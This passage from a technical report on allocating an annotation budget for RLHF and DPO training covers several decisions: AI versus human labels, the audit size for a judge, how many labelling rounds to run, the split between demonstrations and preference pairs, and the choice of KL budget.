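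Rater agreement has to fall almost to chance before AI labels become the better choice, because the gain changes so slowly with the number of labels. This holds only for random disagreement. If raters share a bias, the human plans lose part of their gain in the same way as the AI plan.

Checking the judge's correlation with people's preferences takes a large audit, because raters make mistakes. A correlation of 0.9 means that the judge picks the truly better answer in 86% of random pairs, and a correlation of 0.8 means 80%. But raters who agree with each other 63% of the time are right only about 75% of the time. The judge would therefore agree with raters on 68% of pairs if the correlation is 0.9, and on 65% if it is 0.8. An audit of 385 judgements is too small to distinguish these two cases, but 2,401 judgements are enough.

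Delay hurts the three-round plan most. If the lab needs more than about eight days to retrain and restart labelling, one batch gives a better policy because people label for longer. The plans also depend on the vendor delivering about 58,000 labels a week, which would take 120 people working full-time at five minutes per label. Meta collected more labels per week on average for Llama 2, but Liu and colleagues' team of fewer than 20 annotators produced only 2,000 to 3,000. At that pace, the lab would get at most 18,000 labels in six weeks, and the AI-label plan would be better even if all 18,000 were perfect.

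The least certain assumption is that labels on a retrained policy's answers are worth twice as much as labels on the starting model's answers. Asghari and colleagues measured a tenfold saving, but with updates after every 64 labels and a simulated labeller. If the later labels are worth less than 1.3 times as much, one batch beats three rounds. If they are worth ten times as much, three rounds gain 4.25σ and win 62% of comparisons with one batch. The value of p matters less, since making it 100 times smaller lowers all three gains but leaves the plans in the same order.

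The calculation also leaves out overoptimisation, because it assumes the lab gives each plan the KL budget its labels support. In practice, the risk of getting K wrong is greatest with the one-batch plan, since the lab trains the policy only once and cannot correct a mistake in a later round.

### Splitting the money between demonstrations and preferences

Part of the contract could pay for demonstrations, which are answers that people write for the model to imitate. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) carried out more than 1,000 training runs to find the best split between demonstrations and preference pairs. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples. Demonstrations made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each budget, and the rest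 were preference pairs, used mostly for DPO.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more examples, a larger share of preference pairs usually worked best. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations. At $1 per example, the smaller set would cost $15,000 less.

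Training without demonstrations worked badly, especially for mathematics. The untrained model often answered with a single word or phrase, and preference pairs alone didn't teach it to set out its steps in the required format. Starting with demonstrations, on less than 10% of the budget, improved mathematics results by 15 to 20%. The KL penalty probably contributed to the problem, because it discourages a policy from leaving the reference model's style, and lowering β helped slightly.

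Wang and colleagues measured how much a lab loses by choosing a poor split. They used the same four tasks, budgets of 5,000 to 15,000 examples, and models with up to 14 billion parameters. For the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, 55 to 75% of the possible splits came within 10% of the best result on most tasks.

Small models can help locate this range. The lab trains the smallest model in a family on five different splits, keeps those whose results are within 5 or 10% of the best, and uses the middle of that range for the large model. In tests on models from 1 to 8 billion parameters, this put the larger model within 5% of its best result in 94.3% of cases and within 10% in 97.1%. An even split was less reliable. For Llama models trained on helpfulness, it came within 5% of the best result in only 20% of cases, compared with 95% for the small-model search.

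Wang and colleagues put the cost of a search at about $2.10 in computing time, the same as one run of the 8-billion-parameter model. That figure excludes the cost of data. To test every split of a 10,000-example budget, a lab needs 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 preference pairs, twice as many examples as it plans to buy. The study used existing datasets. A lab without any could search with public or AI-generated data, but nobody has shown that the best range would be the same for its own data.

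The 10% tolerance is also generous. If the best split scores 80% on a mathematics test, a split that scores 72% still counts as near the best. When training barely helps, almost every split qualifies. On helpfulness, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 2.0 before training and 2.3 after it, so Wang and colleagues warn that the wide range of near-best splits there may mean little.

The range of near-best splits can shrink when the lab fixes GPU time instead of the number of examples. DPO takes two to three times as much GPU time per example as imitating demonstrations. When Wang and colleagues fixed GPU time, only one of the tested splits for a 1-billion-parameter model came within 10% of the best on mathematics. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the range covered about a quarter of the possible splits.

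These results don't prove that a wrong choice between fresh labels and conservatism would do equally little harm. In the DPO runs, the preference pairs came from fixed datasets and β was always 0.1, so the study varied neither the freshness of the labels nor the strength of the penalty. In their reinforcement learning runs, Wang and colleagues generally used the test measure itself as the reward, so the reward couldn't rise while quality fell, as it can with an imperfect reward model.

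A mistake in K probably does more harm than a mistake in the split. Demonstrations and preference pairs can partly replace each other, because both teach the model to give better answers. A larger KL budget can't replace missing labels, and it can make the policy worse than it was before training. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, setting β too low reduced DPO's win rate by about three-quarters, far more than a 10% tolerance would allow.

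Small models may still help a lab choose K, since policy size made little difference to the best K in Gao and colleagues' simulations. The simulations covered only two policy sizes, so a lab that chooses K using a small model should audit the large one before release.
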